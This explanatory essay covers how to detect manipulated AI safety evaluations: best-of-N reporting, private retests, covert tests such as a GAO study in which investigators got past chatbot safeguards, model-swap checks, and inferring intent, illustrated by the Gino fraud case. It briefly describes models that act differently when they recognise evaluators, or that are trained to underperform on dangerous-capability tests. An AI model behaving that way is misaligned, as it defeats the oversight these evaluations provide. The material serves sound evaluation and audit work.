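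AI models often give different answers to the same question, so a dangerous model will sometimes pass a safety test. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of passing any one run. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A developer that publishes only its best run can therefore almost always show a pass, without changing the model or falsifying any record.

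The value of a published pass depends on how many runs the developer made to get it. Suppose a safe model would pass 95% of runs, and a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

| Runs behind the published pass | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least once | Chance that the model is safe, given the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
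| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

A pass in a single run is moderately good evidence of safety, but a pass selected as the best of ten runs is almost no evidence. Readers can't tell the two apart unless the developer reports the number of runs. Selecting the worst run can likewise exaggerate danger, because a safe model that passes 95% of runs has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten.

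An outsider can check a published pass by repeating the test under the same conditions, after committing to a set number of runs and to reporting them all. If the model passes only three of ten new runs, the published pass was almost certainly unrepresentative, because a model with a 95% pass rate would do that badly less than once in ten million attempts. But the developer may not have selected the pass from several runs, since a model that passes about 30% of the time could have passed on a single run.

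The more favorable results a developer reports, the less likely it is that luck explains them all. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed five separate tests, and an outsider finds that the model actually passes each one 30% of the time. A developer that ran each test once would get five passes about 0.2% of the time, while one that reported the best of ten runs on each test would get five passes about 87% of the time. Selective reporting is then a much more likely explanation than luck, unless the developer changed the model after testing it or the outsider used different settings.

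### Retests with fresh questions

Repeating a test won't help if the model has already learned the answers. Schools have had a similar problem. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. The economists had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000, and looked for classrooms that stood out in two ways.

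The first indicator was a jump in scores that didn't last. If a teacher corrects the pupils' answer sheets, their scores rise that year, but the pupils have learned nothing extra and tend to fall back the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

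A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th percentile next year would score about 1.71. A class with a gifted teacher might also reach the 95th percentile, but its pupils would keep much of what they had learned. If the pupils made an average gain the next year, the class would score only about 1.15.

The second indicator was a suspicious pattern of answers, which combined four measures:

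- how unlikely it was that a group of pupils would give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions
- how closely the pupils' answers agreed across the whole test
- how much that agreement varied from question to question
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right

Either indicator can have an innocent cause. A class may have one lucky year, and a teacher who spends weeks on fractions will have pupils who give similar answers about fractions. But Jacob and Levitt found that the two indicators were only weakly related in classrooms that probably hadn't cheated, and very strongly related where cheating was likely. A class that was extreme on both was therefore much more suspicious than one that was extreme on only one. The method found little sign of cheating when they put pupils into imaginary classes at random, so it doesn't automatically produce suspects. When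 they simulated cheating by altering answers, it missed many moderate cases, which is one reason they call their estimate a minimum.

The Chicago school system then let the researchers test their predictions by retesting some classrooms under controlled conditions that gave teachers no chance to cheat. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms where they had suspected cheating, while the other retested classrooms kept their gains. A Chicago study in the 1980s had retested 23 suspect schools and 17 comparison schools, and the suspect schools did much worse.

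The design needs comparison classrooms because pupils might do worse on any retest. The questions may be harder, or pupils may not try as hard when the result doesn't count. Both causes should affect honest classrooms too, so only the extra fall in the suspect classrooms' scores points to cheating.

An evaluator could check a suspicious score on an AI test by writing a new, private set of questions to match the public ones, then giving both sets to the suspect model and to comparison models that couldn't have learned the public questions, such as models whose training ended before the questions came out. Suppose the suspect model scores 90% on the public set and 70% on the private one, while the comparison models fall from 75% to 70%. The private questions seem to be about five points harder, so about 15 points of the suspect model's 20-point fall remain unexplained. This estimate would be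 rough, because older models are often weaker and harder questions may affect them differently.

The unexplained 15 points would suggest that the public score overstates the model's ability, but this could happen without anyone cheating. The training data may have included the answers by accident, as seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified.

A developer that wants its model to look safe would want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. The suspicious pattern is therefore the reverse of the one in Chicago, with the model doing much worse on the public questions than on the private ones. In a safeguard test, the model might refuse every published jailbreak but comply with new ones. This has an innocent explanation, because a responsible developer should fix the jailbreaks it knows about. The public score is misleading only if the developer presents it as evidence of how the model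 handles jailbreaks in general.

An evaluator may also need a new set of private questions for each test. If the evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer receives the questions and could train the next model on them.

### Covert tests

A developer that knows who the evaluators are could treat their requests differently, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in the laboratory test than on the road. A covert test prevents this. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

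GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, reports that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone plan an attack. Two did so in a scenario involving a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two in a scenario involving damage to the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts, but got round them with common techniques. They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable.

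MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators chose the platforms using survey and web traffic data and randomly assigned them to the two scenarios. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the report, adds that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised. They planned to stop a test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

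This stopping rule suits the question of whether a persistent person can get past the safeguards. It can't be used to estimate how often people succeed, because the investigators kept trying until they succeeded. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the investigators had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results described one point in time and couldn't support comparisons between platforms.

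OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and, by Brinsa's account, judged that three fell short of its current policy. This failure rate, below 1%, can be consistent with GAO's finding because OpenAI assessed responses one at a time, while GAO asked whether its investigators ended up with usable information. Someone who gets hundreds of responses may need only a few bad ones, or may be able to combine several that look harmless separately.

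According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI also replayed the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them and offered safer alternatives. The report didn't independently verify this. Replaying old requests is an easier test than the original, because a real user who was refused would try something else.

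The companies raised fair questions about how much the chatbots had contributed. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search, and GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT, since the investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. GAO withheld its prompts and methods for safety reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the tests to answer these questions. Covert testers can make mistakes or report their results selectively too, and secrecy makes both harder to detect.

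GAO didn't run announced tests for comparison, so its results also can't show whether developers treat known evaluators differently. An evaluator could check by sending the same requests from an account the developer knows belongs to an evaluator and from ordinary accounts. Sending them over the same days and in random order would keep a software update from affecting one group more than the other. Suppose the model refuses 95% of 200 requests from the known account and 80% of 200 from the ordinary ones. If the accounts made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests.

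Such a gap would show that the announced result doesn't represent what ordinary users get. It could still have an innocent cause, because companies may apply different safeguards to different kinds of customer. According to Brinsa, for instance, SpaceXAI told GAO that it has "unique moderation policies" for registered, paid accounts in the United States. The model might also have recognised the evaluator from the requests themselves, a possibility that Transluce's experiment raised.

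Sending identically worded requests from both accounts helps to separate these explanations. If the gap remains, the developer's service is probably handling the accounts differently, and its engineers should be able to find the rule responsible. If the gap appears only when the requests mention testing, the model's training is a more likely cause.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

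Even an honest evaluation can mislead if the developer sells a different model from the one evaluators tested. Customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their programs send requests and receive answers, so they can't inspect the model itself. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical check for such a difference that needs only the answers.

The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects two batches of answers with the same settings, one from a reference model and one from the API. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers to each. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If both batches come from the same model, two answers from different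 batches should match about as often as two from the same batch. Leaving out a scaling factor, the difference between the batches is

D = (average match within the reference batch) + (average match within the API batch) − 2 × (average match between the batches)

Suppose two answers match at eight positions on average if they come from the same batch, but at only five if they come from different batches. D is then 8 + 8 − 2 × 5, or 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor can pool the answers, split them randomly into two batches and recalculate D, repeating the process many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits produce a D of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the two models differ.

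Gao and colleagues tried the check on models they had altered, for example by adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). With ten answers per prompt, it detected a median of 77.4% of alterations. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but caught only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related ones. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful copies, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two.

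Most of these differences could have an ordinary explanation. Many providers save money through quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely. Others may add a watermark, set up the software wrongly or update the model. A provider can do any of these without meaning to deceive, although customers might reasonably expect to be told. The check also doesn't show whether the altered model is more dangerous than the original.

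Auditors can use the released model as the reference for Llama, but for a closed model such as GPT or Claude, an evaluator would have to keep answers from the original safety test and compare them with the product's answers. The evaluator would need to know about any filters or hidden instructions in the product, because these can change the answers even if the model is the same. A developer that recognised the prompts could send them to the tested model and all other prompts to a different one. The evaluator could make this harder by sending ordinary-looking prompts from ordinary accounts.

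*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and applied the check to three of them. At one provider, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. The paper warns that passing the check does not prove that a provider is serving the right model, because the check covers only the answers that the auditor collected.

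Special hardware can provide stronger evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter its contents. In a typical procedure, the developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the test. The hardware calculates a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After the test, it signs a record of the hashes and the result with a key built into the chip. Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. If the product also runs on such hardware, they can compare hashes to check that it uses the model that was tested.

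Signing the test results together with a hash of the model would detect a swapped model or an altered score, but it would also flag harmless changes, because even a minor bug fix gives the model a new hash. The hash can't show whether the change mattered, so someone would have to test the new version. The signature also can't show whether the test was any good. A developer could run a signed test ten times and publish only the pass, unless the system also logged every run in a record the developer couldn't edit.

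*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that everyone involved has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found practical attacks on trusted execution environments. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware maker, because they let a developer prove that an answer came from a model with a particular hash without revealing the model. For large models, however, producing the proof has generally taken far longer than producing the answer.

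### Audits of a developer that adapts its answers

Hardware checks need the developer's cooperation. Without it, an auditor can only ask questions, and the developer may choose answers that will pass the audit. Computer scientists have studied this problem in fairness audits of programs that make simple decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) considers a company that changes its program after the audit. The new program has to give the same answers to the auditor's questions, or the auditor could catch the company by asking again, but it can change everything else. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate some property μ, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and arrives at the estimate μ̂. The audit is manipulation-proof to within a margin ε if

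max |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

where the maximum covers every program h that the company might use and that agrees with all the answers it has already given. In other words, the company can't move the true figure by more than ε from the estimate without contradicting itself.

This guarantee assumes that the auditor knows what kinds of program the company might use. Suppose the program approves everyone whose credit score is above some cut-off. The auditor can ask about a score in the middle of the range, then one in the middle of the half that contains the cut-off, and so on. After ten questions, the auditor knows the cut-off to within about a thousandth of the range, so the company has almost no room to change it.

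An auditor of a chatbot has no such simple rule. Suppose there are 10,000 possible harmful requests, and the model refuses all 100 that the auditor tries. If the developer could then change the model's answers to the other 9,900 in any way, the true refusal rate could be anywhere between 1% and 100%. The auditor's safest estimate would be 50.5%, with a useless margin of error of 49.5 percentage points either way.

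If the auditor chose the 100 requests at random, and the developer could neither change the model nor recognise the auditor, the auditor could conclude from the same refusals, with 95% confidence, that the true refusal rate was at least about 97%. The two auditors have identical data and reach different conclusions only because they can assume different things about the developer. Covert tests and checks on the deployed model are useful partly because they make the second auditor's assumptions more credible.

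Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study a company that gives the regulator different answers from those it gives its users. They propose that auditors use what they already know about the right answers. Suppose a lender's program approves 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 20 of 50 from another. To hide the gap, the lender tells the auditor that it approves ten more people from the second group. But the auditor has private records of which applicants can repay. Honest answers would differ from these records in about ten cases, and the auditor treats more than 15 differences as suspicious. If all ten extra approvals went to people who can't repay, the total would rise to about 20 and the auditor would notice.

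The lender might still report five false approvals without being caught, which would make a 20-point gap look like a 10-point one. So private knowledge may limit a deception without preventing it. In experiments on two standard datasets, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how much unfairness a company could hide before an auditor detected it. They also worked out conditions under which knowing the right answers does prevent manipulation.

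The auditor's knowledge has to be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a company can easily fool an auditor who relies on public information, such as a published dataset. In the example, a lender that had seen the records could give false answers, as far as possible, about people whom its program had wrongly rejected. Those answers would then agree with the records better than the true ones. An honest lender could fail the audit if its program was less accurate than the auditor expected or the records were out of date.

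These results concern programs with simple outputs, so the guarantees may not carry over to chatbots. Private knowledge may still help. An evaluator who had privately tested a model on ordinary virology could predict roughly how well it should do on more dangerous questions. A much lower score would be suspicious, because the developer might have trained the model to fail that part of the test. But the developer might also have removed dangerous material from the training data, which would be a genuine safety measure.

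Investigators can rule out some innocent explanations by combining methods, as Jacob and Levitt did with their two indicators and their retest. With enough evidence, they may be able to show that a result was unrepresentative or that someone had selected it, but these methods can't show what anyone intended. Even Jacob and Levitt couldn't tell from their Chicago data whether teachers had altered the answer sheets, given pupils the answers during the test or taught them the questions beforehand. Similarly, when two of the companies deleted parts of its investigators' chat histories, GAO couldn't tell from the outside whether a safeguard had removed them or something had gone wrong.

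## How intent is inferred from evidence

Investigators cannot observe an evaluator's intentions, so they infer them from what the evaluator did, wrote and kept. A single fact rarely settles the matter, because most facts that suggest manipulation sometimes appear after an honest mistake too. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often it appears after manipulation. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, uses that ratio to calculate how much the evidence should change the estimated probability of manipulation.

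### Comparing three explanations

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 evaluations with wrong results, each evaluation contains three separate mistakes. Honest error caused 800 of the wrong results (80%), accommodation 150 (15%) and manipulation 50 (5%). All the numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The percentages are prior probabilities, meaning how likely each explanation is before an investigator looks at the evidence in a particular case.

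The investigator picks one of these evaluations and finds that all three mistakes favour the developer. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the developer, the chance that all three help is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Under accommodation, pressure steers most judgments but not all. If each mistake then has a 0.9 chance of helping, the chance that all three do is 0.9³, or about 73%. A manipulator makes sure that every mistake helps, so the chance is 100%.

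The investigator then discovers that someone altered the log of the test runs. Suppose the chance of finding an altered log is 0.01 under error, 0.05 under accommodation and 0.5 under manipulation.

| | Error | Accommodation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong evaluations | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Those with three mistakes favouring the developer | 100 | 109 | 50 |
| Share of that group | 39% | 42% | 19% |
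| Those that also have an altered log | 1 | 5.5 | 25 |
| Share of that group | 3% | 17% | 79% |

Bayes' rule gives the same shares without counting cases. For an explanation H and evidence D,

P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) / P(D)

where P(D) is the sum of P(H) × P(D given H) over all the explanations. For manipulation after the three mistakes, this is 0.05 × 1 / (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.15 × 0.729 + 0.05 × 1), or about 19%. The investigator can use the new shares as the starting point for the next piece of evidence.

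The three mistakes in the developer's favour are eight times as likely under manipulation as under error, but only about 1.4 times as likely as under accommodation. Their direction therefore helps distinguish honest error from the other two explanations, but does little to distinguish manipulation from accommodation. The altered log is ten times as likely under manipulation as under accommodation, because people who give way to pressure usually believe their result and have little reason to hide how they got it, whereas a manipulator has something to hide. It would take about 22 mistakes in the developer's favour to distinguish manipulation from accommodation as well as the log does.

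### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

A reader might reasonably dispute any of these figures, so the next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the probability of manipulation.

| Assumption | After the three mistakes | After the altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19% | 79% |
| Manipulation starts at 1% and error at 84% | 4% | 43% |
| Manipulation starts at 20% and error at 65% | 51% | 94% |
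| The three mistakes share one cause | 9% | 70% |
| The three mistakes share one cause, which always favours the developer | 5% | 62% |
| Honest people alter logs more often (0.2 under error, 0.25 under accommodation) | 19% | 35% |

The starting figures make a large difference. Someone who thinks manipulation is very rare should still consider accommodation slightly more likely than manipulation after seeing the altered log. Since there is no good estimate of the real rate, an investigator should try several starting figures and distrust a conclusion that holds for only one of them.

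If one faulty scoring program produced all three mistakes, they count as a single error, and the fact that all three favoured the developer is much weaker evidence of intent. Their direction is no evidence of intent if honest errors of that kind can only go one way, as when weak elicitation understates a model's capabilities. Investigators therefore need to find out what caused each mistake before they count how many favoured the developer.

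The last row matters most in practice. If evaluators often tidy their logs for ordinary reasons, an altered log is poor evidence of deliberate manipulation by any of them. An investigator can check whether a team does this routinely by looking at how it treated its logs in tests where nothing was at stake.

The calculation can also leave out the true explanation. For example, a rival or an angry colleague might have altered the log to discredit the evaluator. An investigator using Bayes' rule can include this fourth explanation only if they think of it.

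### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

Some kinds of evidence generally distinguish manipulation better than others, although the details of a case can change the order.

Messages that show knowledge are usually the best evidence. If a tester writes that the scoring program is rejecting right answers and that fixing it can wait until after the launch, honest error is no longer a serious possibility. But people joke and speculate in messages, and "we need this number lower" could be an order to cheat or to improve the model's safeguards. A message also shows only what its writer and readers knew. The absence of messages is weak evidence of honest error if one person could have acted alone, but stronger evidence if a scheme would have needed dozens of people, as Volkswagen's did.

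**Altered or deleted records** rank next, below messages, because someone who panics may deliberately hide an honest mistake. People also change or delete records for innocent reasons, such as correcting a typing error, removing duplicate runs or clearing old files on a fixed schedule. An evaluator with an innocent reason will often have kept the original and noted the change. Deleting files the day after a complaint is harder to explain than routine deletion.

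**Conduct after a correction** can show that an honest mistake has become deception. An evaluator who accepts that a figure is wrong but keeps quoting it is misleading people from then on, however the figure arose. This evidence can be mixed, as it was for Marc Hauser, a former Harvard psychologist. According to a *Boston Globe* account quoted in Language Log's *ICYMI*, an internal Harvard report found that he had changed data to show a desired effect and had more than once rebuffed or downplayed questions from his own laboratory. Yet Harvard Magazine's *Marc Hauser "Engaged in Research Misconduct"* reports that he acknowledged to collaborators that his coding in one experiment was incorrect, and nobody wrote the experiment up for publication. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct. People who resist a correction may also sincerely disagree with it, or be following a lawyer's advice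 to say nothing.

**Departures from the written plan** are weaker evidence, because plans often fail for ordinary reasons, such as a server crash or a task that turns out to have two right answers. If the plan was to report the average of five runs and the report gives the best of them, someone chose to make that change, but they could have been under pressure and found a good argument for it. Departures are more suspicious if the evaluator changed the plan after seeing the results and the report doesn't mention it.

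**Benefit** is the weakest evidence of intent. Nearly every developer gains from a reassuring result, honest or not, so the gain barely changes the odds of deliberate manipulation. It mainly helps show which direction a biased result would take. A lack of benefit doesn't rule out manipulation, because the motive may have nothing to do with the result, as may have been true at BF Borgers.

### The Francesca Gino case

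A dispute over research at Harvard Business School shows how investigators combine these kinds of evidence, and how much can remain unresolved. Francesca Gino, then a professor at the school, was known for her research on dishonesty. In 2021, the three professors who write Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, told the school they suspected fraud in four studies she had co-authored. Gino denies all misconduct.

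*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) describes the anomalies in one of these studies, from a 2012 paper that reported that people cheated less if they signed a form at the top instead of at the bottom. The spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, but eight rows in the two groups were out of sequence or shared a number. All eight were among the most extreme results in their groups and supported the hypothesis.

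An Excel file also contains a hidden list of the order in which Excel calculates its formulas. A row that someone moves by hand keeps its old place in this list. Participant 7 appeared in the group that signed at the bottom, but in the list that row came between participants 3 and 10 of the control group, where its number belonged. This suggests that someone moved the row between groups. Another out-of-sequence row seemed to have moved within its own group, which couldn't have changed the result. Uri and colleagues concede that this move may have been a mistake or that they may have misread the list.

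Stronger evidence came from Harvard's investigation, which compared one study's published data with the file on Gino's account at Qualtrics, an online survey service. In the study, from a 2020 paper, 599 people rated how morally impure a networking event made them feel, after some had written about their hopes and others about their duties. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024), one of the bloggers counts 168 rows that differed between the two files, including 104 in which the impurity ratings had changed. All 88 changes in the duties group raised the ratings and all 16 in the hopes group lowered them, so every change favored the hypothesis, and the reported effect was absent from the Qualtrics file.

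If the 104 changes had been independent mistakes, the chance that all of them would help the hypothesis would be far below one in a billion. A single mistake could have changed many rows at once, as one faulty scoring program can spoil several scores. But it would have had to raise some people's ratings in one group, lower other people's in another, and leave most rows unchanged. Accommodation is also a poor fit, because it works through defensible judgments, and replacing a participant's sevens with ones isn't a judgment call.

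#### Gino's explanations

Isaac's *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino* reports that Gino offered Harvard two main explanations. One was honest error, probably by research assistants. The other was that somebody else had tampered with the data, and she named a co-author as the likely culprit. The co-author told The Harvard Crimson that the claims had "no basis in reality", and Harvard's committee found no persuasive evidence for them.

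Gino's side had argued that the published data might be the real data and that an intruder might have altered the Qualtrics file. If so, the published ratings should match what the participants wrote about the event better than the Qualtrics ratings do. Simmons checked the altered rows and found the opposite. For one participant who wrote that the event felt "dirty", the published rating was not dirty at all, while the Qualtrics rating was at the top of the scale. This is good evidence that the Qualtrics file is the original, though it doesn't show who changed the published data.

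If someone has changed a model's scores, an AI investigator could run a similar check by comparing the old and new scores with the model's transcripts. If the new scores fit the transcripts better, the changes were probably corrections.

*Francesca Gino's Best Case Against The Harvard Business School* (Byrne, 2025) reports Gino's argument that the committee had no witness or email to show that she intended anything wrong. Her colleague Gary Pisano, who advised her during the investigation, finds it implausible that she would falsify data, post the result publicly and leave the incriminating originals on her computer. Both points count somewhat in her favour. But a person can change a spreadsheet alone without involving witnesses or emails, and people who don't expect anyone to compare two files have little reason to delete one. Her team also told The College Fix that Harvard had mistaken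 routine data cleaning for fraud, such as excluding participants who didn't follow instructions. That could explain missing rows more easily than changed answers.

The investigators and accusers made mistakes too. Data Colada had found it suspicious that some participants in a third study gave "Harvard" as their year in school. According to The Harvard Crimson, an outside forensic firm found that 20 of the 24 rows with this answer came from the original data, although eight of the 20 contained altered values. Harvard's committee told Gino that the number of participants in one dataset didn't match the paper, then admitted that it had looked up the wrong study. That error went against her, but the direction of a single error is weak evidence of intent, because even an honest mistake will hurt one side or the other.

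#### What Harvard found

In March 2023, the committee investigating Francesca Gino found her responsible for misconduct on all five allegations it considered. It applied the preponderance standard and concluded that she had acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023, *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*). This wording doesn't specify which of the three applied, so the finding doesn't establish that she set out to deceive.

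*Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino* (Byrne, 2024) quotes the committee's observation that the papers spanned eight years and involved different co-authors, laboratory staff and institutions. One careless assistant is therefore unlikely to have caused the problems in all of them. The variety does less to rule out someone who had access to Gino's accounts throughout, though the committee considered tampering by outsiders in four separate studies "highly implausible". Data Colada had picked the four studies with the strongest evidence, so they can't show how common such problems were in the rest of her work.

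The three members disagreed about one allegation, concerning changes to the description of a study's procedures in drafts of the 2012 paper. Gino said she might have made an honest error, and one member thought the evidence insufficient. Authors often revise such descriptions, so a change to one is much easier to explain innocently than a change to a measurement.

#### The disputed file and the lawsuit

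Harvard placed Gino on unpaid leave in June 2023, and she sued that August. In October, she said on her website that she had found the correct dataset for the 2012 study and that it matched the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated this dataset.

*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises a report in which Julian Ackert, a forensic expert hired by Harvard, examined an Excel file from Gino's work laptop. The file was missing from a copy of the laptop that Harvard made in 2021 but present in a copy from 2024. Excel recorded that the file was last saved on 23 September 2023, but the laptop's operating system dated it to July 2010. Copying a file can make the system's date later than Excel's but not earlier, so Ackert concluded that someone had backdated it. The laptop's log shows that someone plugged in a USB drive that day and, 18 seconds later, copied the file over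 an older one with the same name.

The older records in Ackert's report, which bear more directly on the study, indicate that Gino saved a research assistant's clean data on a Saturday evening in 2010 and emailed her co-authors results from an altered version less than 22 hours later. Simonsohn argues that this left too little time for anyone else to have made the changes. Gino had sued Simonsohn and his fellow bloggers, so he isn't neutral, and Ackert was working for Harvard.

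Gino has sworn that the disputed file is genuine, that she found it among materials stored in her former office, and that nobody acting for her backdated it or destroyed evidence. The 2023 saving date is easy to explain innocently, since Excel may save a file when someone opens it, but the 2010 date is harder to explain. Even if a court rejects her account, a fabricated defence would be better evidence of what she did in 2023 than in 2010, because a desperate person who was wrongly accused might also fake a document.

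In November 2026, Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he found a "substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" for Harvard's decision but stressed that he had not determined whether Gino committed misconduct. She has asked him to reconsider the ruling on one claim, for breach of contract. According to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026), she says that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with a timeline of computer files that Harvard relied on for the 2020 study. Harvard's claim that she defamed it by submitting a falsified dataset and its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence are still pending.

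The evidence that someone altered the data is much stronger than the public evidence of any particular person's state of mind. Harvard's findings and the file records point to Gino, but no court has yet tested the most damaging of them.

### Withdrawing a result and punishing a person

Investigators can wrongly accuse honest people or miss manipulators, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. In the imagined 1,000 evaluations, an organisation that punished everyone whose three mistakes favoured the developer would catch all 50 manipulators but also punish about 209 people who hadn't manipulated anything. If it waited until it found an altered log before punishing anyone, it would wrongly punish only six or seven people but miss half of the manipulators.

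A false accusation can end a career. Harvard stripped Gino of tenure in 2025, and it couldn't easily undo the harm if she turned out to be innocent. Suspicion can also spread to others, as it did to the co-author she named. In AI safety, evaluators who expect people to treat every mistake as fraud will also be slower to admit their own. METR published its statistical error and Epoch AI its faulty questions, and both might have hesitated if doing so had meant being accused of rigging.

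Missing a manipulation can be worse for the public. A company may release a dangerous model because of a false result, which may harm many people who had no say in the evaluation. The people who rigged the test also remain free to rig the next one.

The harm from each kind of error determines how much evidence is enough. If wrongly acting does harm F and wrongly failing to act does harm M, acting is better on average when the probability of being right is above F / (F + M). If punishing an innocent person is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 90%, and the 79% in the example falls short. If leaving a false safety result in place is four times as bad as withdrawing a sound one, the threshold for withdrawal is 20%.

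Withdrawing a result is also easier to justify than punishing someone for manipulation, which requires an organisation to show who did what and why. For withdrawal, it needs only enough reason to think the result is unreliable, and error, accommodation and manipulation all count toward that. In the example, the three mistakes had made the result wrong before anyone found the altered log.

The retractions in the Gino case followed this logic. *Prof. Francesca Gino's Libel Claims Against Harvard Business School* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2024) reports that Harvard, in the notices it prepared, stated that altered data had invalidated the results but declined to accuse Gino directly. Her lawyers said she "viewed the retraction as necessary" for one of the papers, even though she disputed the accusation behind it (Fortune, 2023).

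By contrast, they still disagree about how much proof Harvard needed before it could punish her. The committee asked whether misconduct was more likely than not, while Gino argues that Harvard's own rules require "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard. Whatever those rules turn out to require, ending someone's career should take stronger proof than retracting a paper, because a mistake would do more harm.

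If evaluators had to withdraw results over minor faults, a developer that disliked an outside evaluator's findings could search the report for small anomalies and demand a retraction. The evaluator should therefore consider whether a fault could change the conclusion, and publish its reasoning. It can also suspend a doubtful result while someone repeats the test, and reinstate it if the repeat confirms it.

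## What the law requires to be proved

A company that publishes a false safety result may have lied, been careless or made a mistake that nobody could reasonably have caught, and laws differ on which of these they punish. US securities law usually requires proof of at least recklessness, and so does the federal research misconduct rule. Under California's consumer law, the state can win even if everyone at the company believed what it published.

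### Securities fraud

Investors in an AI developer may lose money if its safety claims are false, because a dangerous model can lead to lawsuits or a cancelled launch. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors must also prove scienter, which the Supreme Court described in 1976 as an intent "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, which they usually define as an extreme departure from ordinary care.

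Since 1995, investors have had to meet part of this burden before they can demand the company's internal documents. Their complaint must state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), shareholders accused a telecommunications equipment maker and its chief executive of overstating demand for its products. The Supreme Court held that the inference of scienter must be "at least as compelling as any opposing inference of nonfraudulent intent".

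In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong evaluations, three mistakes in the developer's favour made manipulation 19% likely, compared with 39% for honest error. A complaint based on those mistakes alone would fail. With the altered log, the probability of manipulation rose to 79%, which should be enough for the complaint to proceed. Read literally, *Tellabs* could also allow a claim that is probably wrong to proceed. For example, if manipulation is 40% likely, honest error 35% and accommodation 25%, manipulation is more compelling than either innocent explanation. The investors would still lose at trial, where they must show that fraud is more likely than not.

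The Supreme Court sent *Tellabs* back to an appeals court, which in 2008 considered how likely it was that false information from subordinates had led managers to make careless mistakes. The court found it hard to believe that no senior manager knew about falling demand for the company's most important product, and it let the case continue. It was also wary of combining what different employees knew. If one person writes a false sentence in good faith and a colleague who knows the truth never sees it, neither has tried to deceive anyone. This could easily happen at an AI developer, where the people who write a system card may not have run the tests.

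### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a developer is excused if its statement was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

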